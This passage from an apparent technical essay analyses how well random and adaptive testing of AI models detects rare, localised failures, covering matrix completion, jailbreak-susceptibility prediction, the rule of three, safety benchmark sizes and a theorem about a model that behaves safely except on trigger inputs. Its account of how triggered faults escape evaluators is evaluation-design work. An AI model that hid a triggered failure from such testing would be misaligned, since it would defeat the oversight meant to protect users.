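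No passive method, meaning one that fixes its entries in advance, can match this. Krishnamurthy and Singh's bound covers every such plan, including plans that observe whole columns, combined with any method of filling in the rest. For tables like this one, the bound implies that a passive plan that observes 100,000 entries has at least a 45% chance of error in the worst case. To do well, a passive plan has to observe a number of entries comparable to the size of the whole table.

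Passive sampling can detect the unusual column here but fails to recover it. Observing one entry in each column is certain to reveal which column is unusual, and takes only 1,000 entries. But the signs in that column are independent, so the one observed entry doesn't help predict the other 999, and a passive sampler can't go back to observe them.

*Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling* (Balcan and Zhang, 2016) later reduced the total number of test entries to the order of μ0 r n log(r/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. *Optimal Adaptive Matrix Completion* (Ramazanli and Poczos, 2020) replaced μ0 with a simpler quantity, the smallest number of rows in which any pattern formed from the table's columns is non-zero. For a table with 1,000 rows, rank 5 and a 5% chance of failure, about 18 test entries per column are enough if every pattern is non-zero in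 at least 500 rows. If some pattern is non-zero in only 10 rows, the number rises to about 920, nearly the whole column.

They also found that spread in one direction can make up for concentration in the other. If the only non-zero entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 table fill a single row, a few fixed test rows would probably miss it. But a version of the method that keeps drawing new random entries from every column has many chances to hit it. Their bound for a 95% chance of success is about 14,000 entries. For a single non-zero cell, it exceeds the million entries in the table.

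Adaptive sampling can't help find that cell because every observation before the right one is a zero. Each zero rules out one position but doesn't show which of the others to try next, so the sampler would do just as well by choosing the whole sequence of positions beforehand. Krishnamurthy and Singh note that even an adaptive method may have to observe every entry.

### Failures that many models share

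Test results can be arranged in a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each input, and an entry of 1 if the model fails on that input or 0 if it doesn't. If the models and inputs are fixed and each pair has one settled result, the table is an ordinary matrix, and the theorems apply to it directly if it meets their conditions. Conclusions about inputs that aren't in the table rely on analogy.

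Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2014), in *Adjusting Leverage Scores by Row Weighting*, object that adaptive methods are unrealistic for film ratings, since nobody can make every user rate a given film or pay one user to rate every film. Testers of AI models have more freedom. They can send any prompt on their list to any model they have access to, and are limited mainly by cost.

Suppose we have 100 models and 10,000 inputs, for a million possible tests, and 50 of the models fail on one particular input. If we try every input on five randomly chosen models, we run 50,000 tests and have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure on that input. If we see one, we need at most 95 more tests to find out exactly which models fail on it. The failure is easy to find, even though it occurs on only one input in 10,000, because it affects many models.

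If only one model fails on that input, the same 50,000 tests have a 5% chance of finding the failure. For a 95% chance, we would have to try every input on 95 of the 100 models. Results from the other models don't help, since they all behave normally on that input. The failing model's results on other inputs don't help either.

| Where the failure occurs | Chance that five random models per input reveal it |
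|---|---|
| One input, 50 of 100 models | About 97% |
| One model, 200 of 10,000 inputs | More than 99.9% |
| One model, one input | 5% |

A developer with a single new model can use the same idea by first testing it on inputs that made earlier models fail. This is a reasonable way to find inherited or common weaknesses, but it doesn't help find faults unique to the new model.

Real results are also noisier than these examples, because models vary their replies and judges make mistakes. Methods designed to handle noise can make an isolated failure harder to see. Ramazanli and Poczos extend their algorithm to tables in which some columns are pure noise. They classify a column as noise if removing it lowers the table's rank, which means that the column contains a pattern the other columns can't reproduce. An input on which an unusual combination of models fails would also fit this description,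 so testers using such a method would need to check the columns it discarded.

Even for shared failures, Krishnamurthy and Singh's method has to sample entries from every column. A red team can do this for the prompts on its list by trying each one with a few models, but it can't try every prompt that a user might write. If all 100 models fail on a prompt that isn't on the list, testing more models on the listed prompts won't reveal that failure.

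## Do tables of evaluation results satisfy the condition?

We can ask whether a table of models' results on test inputs has low rank and whether it is incoherent. Several research groups have filled in such tables from partial results, mainly to avoid running every test. Their predictions are fairly accurate on average. This is good evidence that the tables have roughly low rank, but much weaker evidence that they are incoherent, because a few badly wrong predictions barely change an average.

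### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage it gets right. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects scores that developers and independent testers had published by May 2026. It keeps models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which leaves 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The resulting table contains 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23.3%.

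They describe the table as effectively rank 2, meaning that two patterns account for most of the differences between models. Their main evidence is that rank 2 gave the smallest errors when they hid some known scores and predicted them with fits of different ranks. They also examined some very small tables without gaps, in which two patterns explained more than 90% of the variation. But one of these tables has 13 benchmarks and only 6 models, so subtracting each benchmark's average leaves at most five patterns. Two patterns out of five would explain much of the variation even in unrelated scores, though probably not the 96% they found there.

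The first pattern is roughly general ability, and it ranges from small or old models to the strongest recent ones. The second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search.

Their prediction method, BenchPress, first rescales percentages to stretch differences near 0 and 100. It then predicts each missing score from the model's average and the benchmark's average, plus a rank-2 correction. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing the benchmark's average. On tables they built from two other public collections, the median error was about 2.9 points.

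However, accuracy varies widely between models and benchmarks. The typical error for the least predictable model is about 40 times that for the most predictable one. Predictions are worse for models that don't resemble any others in the table, and for benchmarks with few scores or a wide spread of scores. Most benchmarks correlate strongly with at least one other, and the median correlation between a benchmark and its best match is 0.97. The lowest is 0.62, between a safety benchmark and a coding test. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that ability scores may predict safety results less well than they predict each other.

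BenchPress can also rank its predictions by how much to trust them, based on how much the predictions from different methods differ and how many related scores are available. The median error is 1.8 points for the most trusted fifth of predictions. The ranking helps testers decide which benchmarks they still need to run.

The theorems about random samples don't apply to this table, because popular models and popular benchmarks have far more scores than the rest. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) note in *N²-Bench* that two standard completion methods have guarantees when entries are missing completely at random, but can fail when an entry's absence depends on its value or on some hidden factor. In their tests on real data, one of the two methods did badly on film ratings and on step counts from a health study, while the other did about as well as the alternatives.

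Zeng and Papailiopoulos can check a prediction only against a published score, so the 4.6-point error comes from the 2,604 published scores. The 8,568 missing scores may be harder to predict, especially if developers tend not to publish embarrassing results.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, they used only older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores to predict the rest. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But these figures count each known score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, a model from xAI, had 21 published scores. Once ten are known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the other eleven. The reported error of 0.5 points for this model is therefore the error of the best of eleven predictions.

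### Results on single prompts

A benchmark score is already an average over many prompts. Other researchers use tables with a column for each prompt, where a single failure would be visible.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, UCB-E-LRF, which is designed to find the best of 100 to 200 models or instructions without trying all of them on every question. It fits 64 rank-1 tables, each to a slightly different random selection of the results so far, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. It next tests the most promising candidate on the question where the tables disagree most. Zhou and colleagues could usually identify the best candidate with 5–15% of the full number of tests. Rank 1 worked better than rank 2 or 5, which they attribute to higher ranks needing more results.

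Disagreement between fits is a poor way to find isolated failures. If every result so far is a success, all 64 tables predict success on every question, so the method gives no basis for testing one untried question rather than another.

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, estimate a new model's average score instead of looking for a winner. They add the new model's results on a random sample of prompts to a table of older models' results, then predict the rest with a rank-16 fit. The predictions may be too high or too low overall, so they adjust the predicted average by the average difference between predicted and real results on the sampled prompts. If the predictions average 80% over all prompts but are 3 points too high on the sampled ones, the estimate is 77%. Each prediction in this comparison comes from a fit that excluded the real result it is compared with.

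They tested the method on five datasets, covering instruction-following, multiple-choice questions, answers with supporting evidence, translation and software repair. When only a small share of prompts had results, the confidence intervals for a model's average were more than 20% narrower than those from ordinary sampling, and more than 30% narrower on one dataset. The method needed about 45% of the prompts to match the precision of ordinary sampling with 60%. Filling in the table without the correction did not give valid intervals, and sometimes gave worse estimates than ordinary sampling.

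These results depend only partly on low rank. Fisch and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their intervals are valid for large random samples even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only widen the intervals. So the intervals are evidence for low rank because they are narrower, not because they are valid, since the predictions must have contained useful information to narrow them.

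The singular values provide more direct evidence. In each of the five datasets, 16 patterns or fewer explain more than half of the variation. This finding is weak for two of the datasets because they cover few systems. The software-repair table has only 12, so it cannot contain more than 12 patterns, and the table of answers with evidence has only 21. The finding is more informative for the instruction-following table, which has 221 models, and the multiple-choice table, which has 108.

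Even in those tables, nearly half of the variation may lie outside the first 16 patterns. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's complete tables of benchmark scores, two patterns explained over 90% of it. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the models and calculations differ, but we expect fewer patterns to explain more of the variation in benchmark scores, because averaging over many prompts removes much of what is peculiar to each one.

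A more flexible completion method doesn't necessarily do better. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on more than a million synthetic tables and applied it to real ones without further training. The network explained more of the variation than a standard regression method on two tables of language-model results, and less on two others. Its predictions for untested entries also rest on an assumption about structure, because they depend on the kinds of synthetic table its developers chose to generate.

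### Susceptibility to jailbreaks

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, come closer to red-teaming. They predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of models that give similar replies, because such models tend to have similar rates. To compare replies, they send the same small set of attack prompts to every model, convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure how far apart the models' replies are. They then combine the prediction with the success rate they observe on the new model.

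The main experiment covered 79 models and 2,622 attack prompts. It repeatedly used 50 of the models to make predictions about the other 29, trying to identify the most susceptible quarter. With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, the predictions scored 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.25. The judge for this result counts a reply as a successful attack if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The judge therefore measures how often a model fails to refuse, which is not the same as how often it gives harmful help.

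Ordinary sampling accounts for most of the saving. At 50 prompts, the combined prediction gives, on average, 84% of the weight to the new model's own success rate and 16% to its resemblance to other models. The resemblance contributes most when testers use no more than about five prompts. Harmless prompts were about as useful as typical harmful ones for determining which models resemble each other. Helm and colleagues suggest that the method detects a general tendency in a model's behavior rather than a weakness to a particular kind of attack.

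A general tendency helps in deciding which models need attention first, but it hardly changes when an attack prompt works on only one model. Such a prompt raises the attack success rate on that model by 0.04 percentage points, and a random set of 50 prompts would include it only 1.9% of the time. Helm and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

### What average error leaves out

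Suppose a table has 100 models and 10,000 prompts, with a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each success. If a completed table has one wrong cell, its mean squared error rises by at most one in a million. If every other cell is off by 0.05, the mean squared error is 0.0025, and the wrong cell increases it by only 0.04%. The median error stays the same. The share of variation that a few patterns explain is also a kind of average, so a single cell affects it just as little.

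Confidence intervals for a model's average score have the same limitation. If a model succeeds on 80% of 1,000 random prompts, a 90% interval extends about 2.1 percentage points in each direction, and an interval 30% narrower extends about 1.5. One additional failure among 10,000 prompts lowers the model's true average by 0.01 points, which is too small a change for any realistic improvement in these intervals to reveal.

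An isolated failure barely changes a benchmark score, even when the score is measured rather than predicted. One dangerous reply in a benchmark with 500 prompts changes the score by 0.2 points, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same prompts again can change a score by 1 to 3 points. A tester looking for localised failures therefore needs results for individual prompts, and the evidence that tables of those results have low rank is weaker.

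The main results of Zeng and Papailiopoulos and of Fisch and colleagues don't include leverage scores or the largest error in any single cell. The closest information to leverage scores is the range of the 133 benchmarks' weights in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's first pattern, which runs from 0.042 to 0.097. If the weights were equal, each would be 0.087. The largest squared weight is about 1.25 times the average squared weight, so if this were the only pattern, μ0 for the benchmarks would be about 1.25, close to the value of 1 for equal weights.

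There are several reasons not to rely on this figure. Most entries in the table behind it are predictions, and each benchmark was rescaled to have the same spread, which tends to even out the weights. The figure also uses only the strongest pattern, so it leaves out any isolated exceptions. In the earlier table of ones with a single cell of 1.01, keeping only the strongest pattern would give a μ0 of almost exactly 1 instead of 500.

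Researchers could learn more from tables in which older models already have a result for every prompt, because they can calculate leverage scores without first filling in gaps. The scores would depend on how many patterns they counted. In a table of 100 models and 10,000 prompts, random variation alone will usually bring the rank up to 100, which gives every model a leverage score of 1. The row scores are then perfectly even, but only because no model's results are a weighted sum of the others'.

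A more useful check for red-teaming would be to hide known rare failures, complete the table, and count how many the completion predicts. This would test the method on the cells that matter most, although only for kinds of failure that someone has already found.

### How far the analogy goes

The comparison between matrix completion and red-teaming works best for untested cells. If every sampled result is a 0, nuclear-norm minimisation returns a table of zeros, because any non-zero entry would increase the norm. A red team makes the same inference when it finds no failures in its sample and concludes that the model has none.

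The comparison also extends to tables with real patterns. A low-rank fit predicts an untested result from what the model has in common with other models and what the prompt has in common with other prompts. If the model behaves unusually only on that prompt, the fit predicts ordinary behaviour. Several different fits may agree on this prediction, but their agreement doesn't rule out an exception when the data contain no evidence of it.

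But the theorems concern a table with a fixed number of columns, and possible prompts don't form a list that anyone could test. Language models read text in small units called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. If the required sample grows in proportion to the number of columns, nobody could collect one large enough. Even methods built for evaluation tables assume a fixed list, which Zhou and colleagues name as a limitation of their own work. Red-teamers can avoid the problem by stating a distribution from which they draw prompts, but their conclusions then apply to that distribution instead of a table.

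Low rank is also informative only when the table covers several models. A table for one model has a single row, so its rank is at most 1 whatever the results are, and knowing the rank doesn't help predict results on untested prompts. For that, testers need results from other models or some other reason to expect similar behaviour on different prompts.

Incoherence also does not make up for high rank. Suppose 1,000 models each fail on exactly one of 1,000 prompts, and no two models fail on the same prompt. Every row and every column then has a leverage score of 1, so μ0 is 1 and the table meets the incoherence condition as well as any table can. But its rank is 1,000, and knowing some models' failures barely helps in finding the others. Localised failures that differ from model to model could therefore make the method fail even when the table is perfectly incoherent.

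Red-teamers also choose their inputs, so the theorems about uniform samples don't apply to their tests. By choosing well, they may find a failure that a uniform sample would miss, but their results then no longer give a simple failure rate.

Detecting a failure can take far fewer tests than recovering a whole table. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table that is all zeros except for a 100 by 100 block of ones, a random cell has a 1% chance of being a 1, so about 300 random cells give a 95% chance of finding a 1. Recovering the whole table with the same confidence takes about 80,000 random cells, because the sample has to include a 1 from each of the block's 100 rows and 100 columns.

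The chance of detecting a failure depends on the failure region's mass, while incoherence determines how hard it is to recover a low-rank table from a random sample. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 table whose only ones fill a single row has a μ0 of 1,000, the maximum, and so does a table with just one 1. A 95% chance of finding a 1 takes about 3,000 random cells in the first table, because a thousandth of its cells are ones, and 950,000 in the second.

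## What a red-team sample with no failures rules out

The chance of detecting a failure depends only on the number of random tests and the probability that each one falls in the failure region, so we can calculate it with elementary probability and don't need the comparison with tables.

### The chance of missing a failure region

Suppose a failure region has mass ε under the test distribution, every input in it makes the model fail, and the judge recognises every failure. One random test misses the region with probability 1 − ε. If testers draw n inputs independently, all of them miss it with probability

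(1 − ε)ⁿ.

When ε is small, this is very close to e^(−nε). To keep the chance of a miss at or below η, it is therefore enough to run

n = ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For a region with a mass of one in a thousand and a 5% chance of a miss, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gets 2,996 tests from this formula. Srivastava calls this number a requirement, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient, and the exact minimum is 2,995.

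| Mass of the failure region | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests for a 99% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
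| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | about 30 million | about 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | about 300 million | about 460 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, but ruling out a region with a tenth of the probability mass takes ten times as many. The number also rises tenfold if inputs in the region produce the failure in only one reply out of ten, or if the judge recognises only one failure in ten.

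Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. If the system barely met this requirement, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

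Language models are easier to test because a developer can send many prompts at once. But at one cent per test, three billion tests would cost $30 million. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless replies would also produce about 30,000 false alarms.

### The rule of three

A series of n tests with no failures can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, a failure rate higher than 3/n would produce no failures in n tests less than 5% of the time.

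Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular serious complication with an operation. They advise using it for more than 30 cases. With 10 cases, it gives an upper limit of 30% on the risk, while the exact limit is 26%.

The rule also applies to road deaths. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

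*Lumos* (2025) describes a system for certifying language models. It uses a more general version of the calculation above, which also allows for some failures. In one example, a model's replies must be safe at least 99% of the time on a stated distribution of harmful prompts. By the simpler calculation above, 299 independent tests without a failure would support the claim that a model meets this requirement, with 95% confidence.

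The upper limit is not a best guess, and it doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. That claim would need a prior, an assumption about how likely each rate was before the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates when no failures have been seen. After 520 clean tests, for example, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 0.10%. The paper recommends basing the prior on the information we have, which for a red team might include failure rates found in similar models.

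### How far a clean run should change our minds

Kaur measures the value of a clean run by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the failure rate is an unacceptable p, and under the other it is an acceptable rate, usually p/2. The likelihood ratio shows how much more or less probable the clean run is under the unacceptable rate:

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

We multiply the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. With 520 tests and a p of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. If both rates seemed equally likely before the tests, the chance of the higher one falls from 50% to about 44%, so the clean run changes little. With a p of 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and the chance falls from 50% to about 7%.

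Kaur then asks how rare a failure can be before clean runs stop being useful. If N is the largest number of independent tests that anyone can afford, r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and τ is the factor by which the odds have to fall, the boundary is at a rate of about

ln(1/τ)/(N(1 − r)).

If the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one, 100,000 tests with no failures at least halve the odds that the system's rate is unacceptable only when the unacceptable rate is about 1 in 72,000 or higher. Below that, the effect shrinks gradually. At half that rate, 100,000 clean tests still reduce the odds by about 29%.

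How far the odds have to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds then have to fall by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean tests if the unacceptable rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

The number of clean tests needed depends heavily on which two failure rates we compare. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1% and we want its odds against the acceptable rate to fall tenfold. If the acceptable rate is 0.5%, we need 458 clean tests. If it is 0.9%, we need about 2,280, because the two rates would produce almost the same results. If the alternative is that the model never fails, 230 are enough.

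Comparing a failure rate with half that rate is a suitable way to check a developer's claim to have halved the number of harmful replies, but it is less suitable for a failure so serious that people want to know whether it can happen at all.

### What one failure adds

Suppose exactly one of the 520 tests finds a failure. The likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 0.1% against 0.05% is then 1.54, which raises the chance of the higher rate from 50% to only about 61%. A single failure doesn't help much in choosing between the two rates because both allow for occasional failures. If both rates were much lower, with one still twice the other, the ratio would approach 2 but never exceed it.

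If the alternative is instead that no failure region exists, one confirmed failure rules it out, because under that hypothesis failures never happen. In practice, some doubt may remain about whether the failure was real. Kaur points out that if a procedure produces a false finding 1% of the time, a reproduced finding has a likelihood ratio of about 100.

A clean run is weak evidence that no failure region exists. If we started with even odds between no failure region and one with a mass of one in a million, 520 clean tests would lower the probability that the region exists from 50% to 49.99%.

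Kaur also claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this is true for 520 tests when the unacceptable failure rate is above about 0.13% and the acceptable rate is half of it. But above about 0.27%, the single failure also supports the lower rate. Kaur's main example, in which a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, uses rates of 1% and 0.5%. We would expect about five failures in 520 tests at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so finding only one suggests the lower rate. Both results in the example therefore suggest a safer model, so it doesn't show that a clean run can outweigh a failure that counts against the model. That happens only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

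The framework also covers red teams that search for failures instead of sampling at random. If a tester sends a hundred prompts and chooses each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial. Suppose such a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, a random sample would need about 4,400 tests without a failure to reduce the odds as much. But if the search also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

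To measure the 90% figure, testers need a model that they know has the failure. For localised failures, a fair trial also requires searchers who don't know the trigger. A team that reliably finds familiar jailbreaks may have almost no chance of finding an unfamiliar trigger, in which case an unsuccessful search is very weak evidence that the model has no such trigger.

### Eight test suites and the case for sampling

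Kaur applies these calculations to eight public test suites. The table shows the results for the five suites whose sizes the paper gives, assuming that a model passes every test and that the prompts are independent.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure | Chance of missing a 0.01% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
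| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (a subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Zero failures in AdvBench's 520 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the prompts represented ordinary use, a model with that failure rate that received 2.5 billion messages a day, as ChatGPT did in mid-2025, would fail about 14 million times a day.

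The audit covers only the suites' size. Kaur assumes the failure rates and doesn't test any models. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either has little to do with whether the model would help someone cause harm.

Kaur aims partly to defend such suites against the view that they are nearly worthless, and the defence is good for common failures. If a failure occurs on 1% of prompts, 299 independent tests give a 95% chance of finding it, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A clean run on AdvBench also reduces the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by a factor of almost 14. A developer who fixes every failure such a suite reveals has probably removed many of the problems users would meet most often.

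Larger samples can also measure somewhat rarer failures. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 520 replies would contain no violations 78% of the time, but a sample of 100,000 would contain about 47, enough for a fairly precise estimate.

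Comparing two models takes more tests than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. According to Kaur, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time but too small to show that it fails less often than its predecessor.

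### When prompts resemble one another

All these figures assume the tests are independent, but testers often write a few templates and then many variations on each. A model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too, so the later variations add less information.

Statisticians describe this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose 520 prompts come from 20 templates with 26 variations each. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.5 and the effective sample size is about 149.

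Kaur warns against putting this smaller number into the formula for a clean run, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing zero failures. In this example, doing so gives a 22% chance of missing a 1% failure. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between templates and gives about 8%. Both figures are far above the 0.5% for independent prompts, so even the favourable case for sampling depends on how the testers wrote their prompts. If all the variations on a template always produced the same result, the 520 prompts would amount to 20 tests, with an 82% chance of missing the failure.

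In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of this kind in real test sets. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and checked whether the prompts formed clusters. The prompts clustered to some degree in all 15 sets or subsets they examined, including parts of HarmBench and of Garak, a collection of security tests.

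They then ran four sets of Garak attacks on two small language models, using a statistical model in which similar prompts share a success rate. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to a suite of 520 prompts, the suite would be equivalent to between 93 and 400 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, since a model may fail on one prompt but not on another with a similar meaning.

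The overlap can be far greater. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per rule. Results for questions on the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* isn't a safety test, but a red team that generates dozens of prompts from each template could have the same problem.

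Prompts can be independent even if many are nearly identical. If a language model writes each prompt separately from the same fixed instruction, the prompts are independent draws, and (1 − ε)ⁿ remains correct for the distribution that the instruction defines. However, this distribution may be very narrow. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that language models asked for many test items tend to repeat a few patterns and include too few unusual cases. A run with no failures is then strong evidence that the tested model rarely fails on those patterns, but weak evidence about other inputs.

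Several replies to one prompt also form a group. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that prompts with no observed failures can still have different failure probabilities. Ten harmless replies to a prompt are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 26%.

Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts, with five replies to each, and found at least one harmful reply on four of them. The failure rate for prompts is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. The failure rate for replies can't be calculated because the report doesn't include how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Kaur also reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and tests. None included the correlations needed to calculate an effective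 sample size.

### When test inputs differ from real use

A test run with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the distribution from which the testers drew their inputs. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators may not make clear whether a score describes performance on a particular set of questions or on the wider population those questions represent. Running all 520 AdvBench prompts gives the failure rate on those prompts, apart from random variation in the replies. We can extend the result to other prompts only if the 520 are a random sample of some larger population, and to users only if that population resembles what users send.

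Kaur shows that a failure region may have almost no mass under the test distribution and almost all the mass in deployment. Any number of clean tests is then compatible with a model that fails nearly every time someone uses it. To rule this out, we need an assumption that connects the two distributions. For example, suppose we knew that no kind of input was more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing. A failure region's mass in deployment could then be at most ten times its mass in testing, and 520 clean tests would limit the deployment failure rate to 5.7%. But a user who has found a working jailbreak can send it every day, so there may be no such limit for deliberate attacks.

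Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This isn't surprising, since the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most users don't make any. As Kaur acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

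OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against taking error rates on its most difficult test conversations as estimates for ordinary traffic, because the company chose those conversations for being hard. A revision six days later added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### A lower bound on the error of random testing

Srivastava proves that this mismatch limits every method of estimating risk from random tests. In the theorem, an evaluator draws m inputs from the test distribution, sees only the model's outputs, and estimates the model's average loss in deployment. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1. Inputs that contain a trigger have probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. L is the difference between the average loss on those inputs and the average loss on all others.

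The proof uses two models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except when the input contains a trigger. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains a trigger, and the evaluator then has no way to tell which model produced the results. But the two models' losses in deployment differ by at least δL. Suppose we choose between them by tossing a coin. When the results don't distinguish the models, the evaluator's estimate will be closer to the wrong model's loss at least half of the time, and each time this happens the error is at least δL/2. For at least one of the two models, the average error is therefore at least

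(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about a table with one non-zero cell, but here it gives a theorem about testing itself.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, and a customer who drives only in snow. Suppose snow appears in 1 in 10,000 test scenes. One car always drives safely, and another drives safely except in snow, where it always fails. For this customer, δ and L are both 1. A random sample of 1,000 test scenes has a 90% chance of containing no snow, and by the theorem, the estimated failure rate will be wrong by an average of at least 23 percentage points for one of the two cars.

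The true minimum is about twice as large, because the proof ignores any error in estimates that are closer to the right answer. When no scene contains snow, the evaluator has to treat both cars alike, although one has a failure rate of 0% for this customer and the other 100%. Any estimate's errors for the two cars add up to at least 100 points, so they average at least 50. Multiplying by the 90% chance of seeing no snow gives a minimum of about 45 points.

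With 30,000 test scenes, the chance of seeing no snow falls to 5%, and this minimum falls to about 2.5 points. Random testing can therefore still be useful despite the mismatch, but the number of tests has to be large compared with 1/ε, however common the trigger is in deployment.

The theorem is about the worst case. Srivastava constructs the unsafe model so that it gives no sign of its fault on ordinary inputs, and notes that the result doesn't show that typical trained models behave this way. Other theorems in the paper cover testers who choose inputs adaptively or can see inside the model.

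The evaluator in this theorem also doesn't know what deployment will be like. A tester who knew that the customer lived somewhere snowy could drive both cars in the snow and tell them apart with one test each. But testers can more easily learn about the weather than about an unusual prompt phrase that nobody has thought to try.

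## Forecasting the worst case from the failures that are visible

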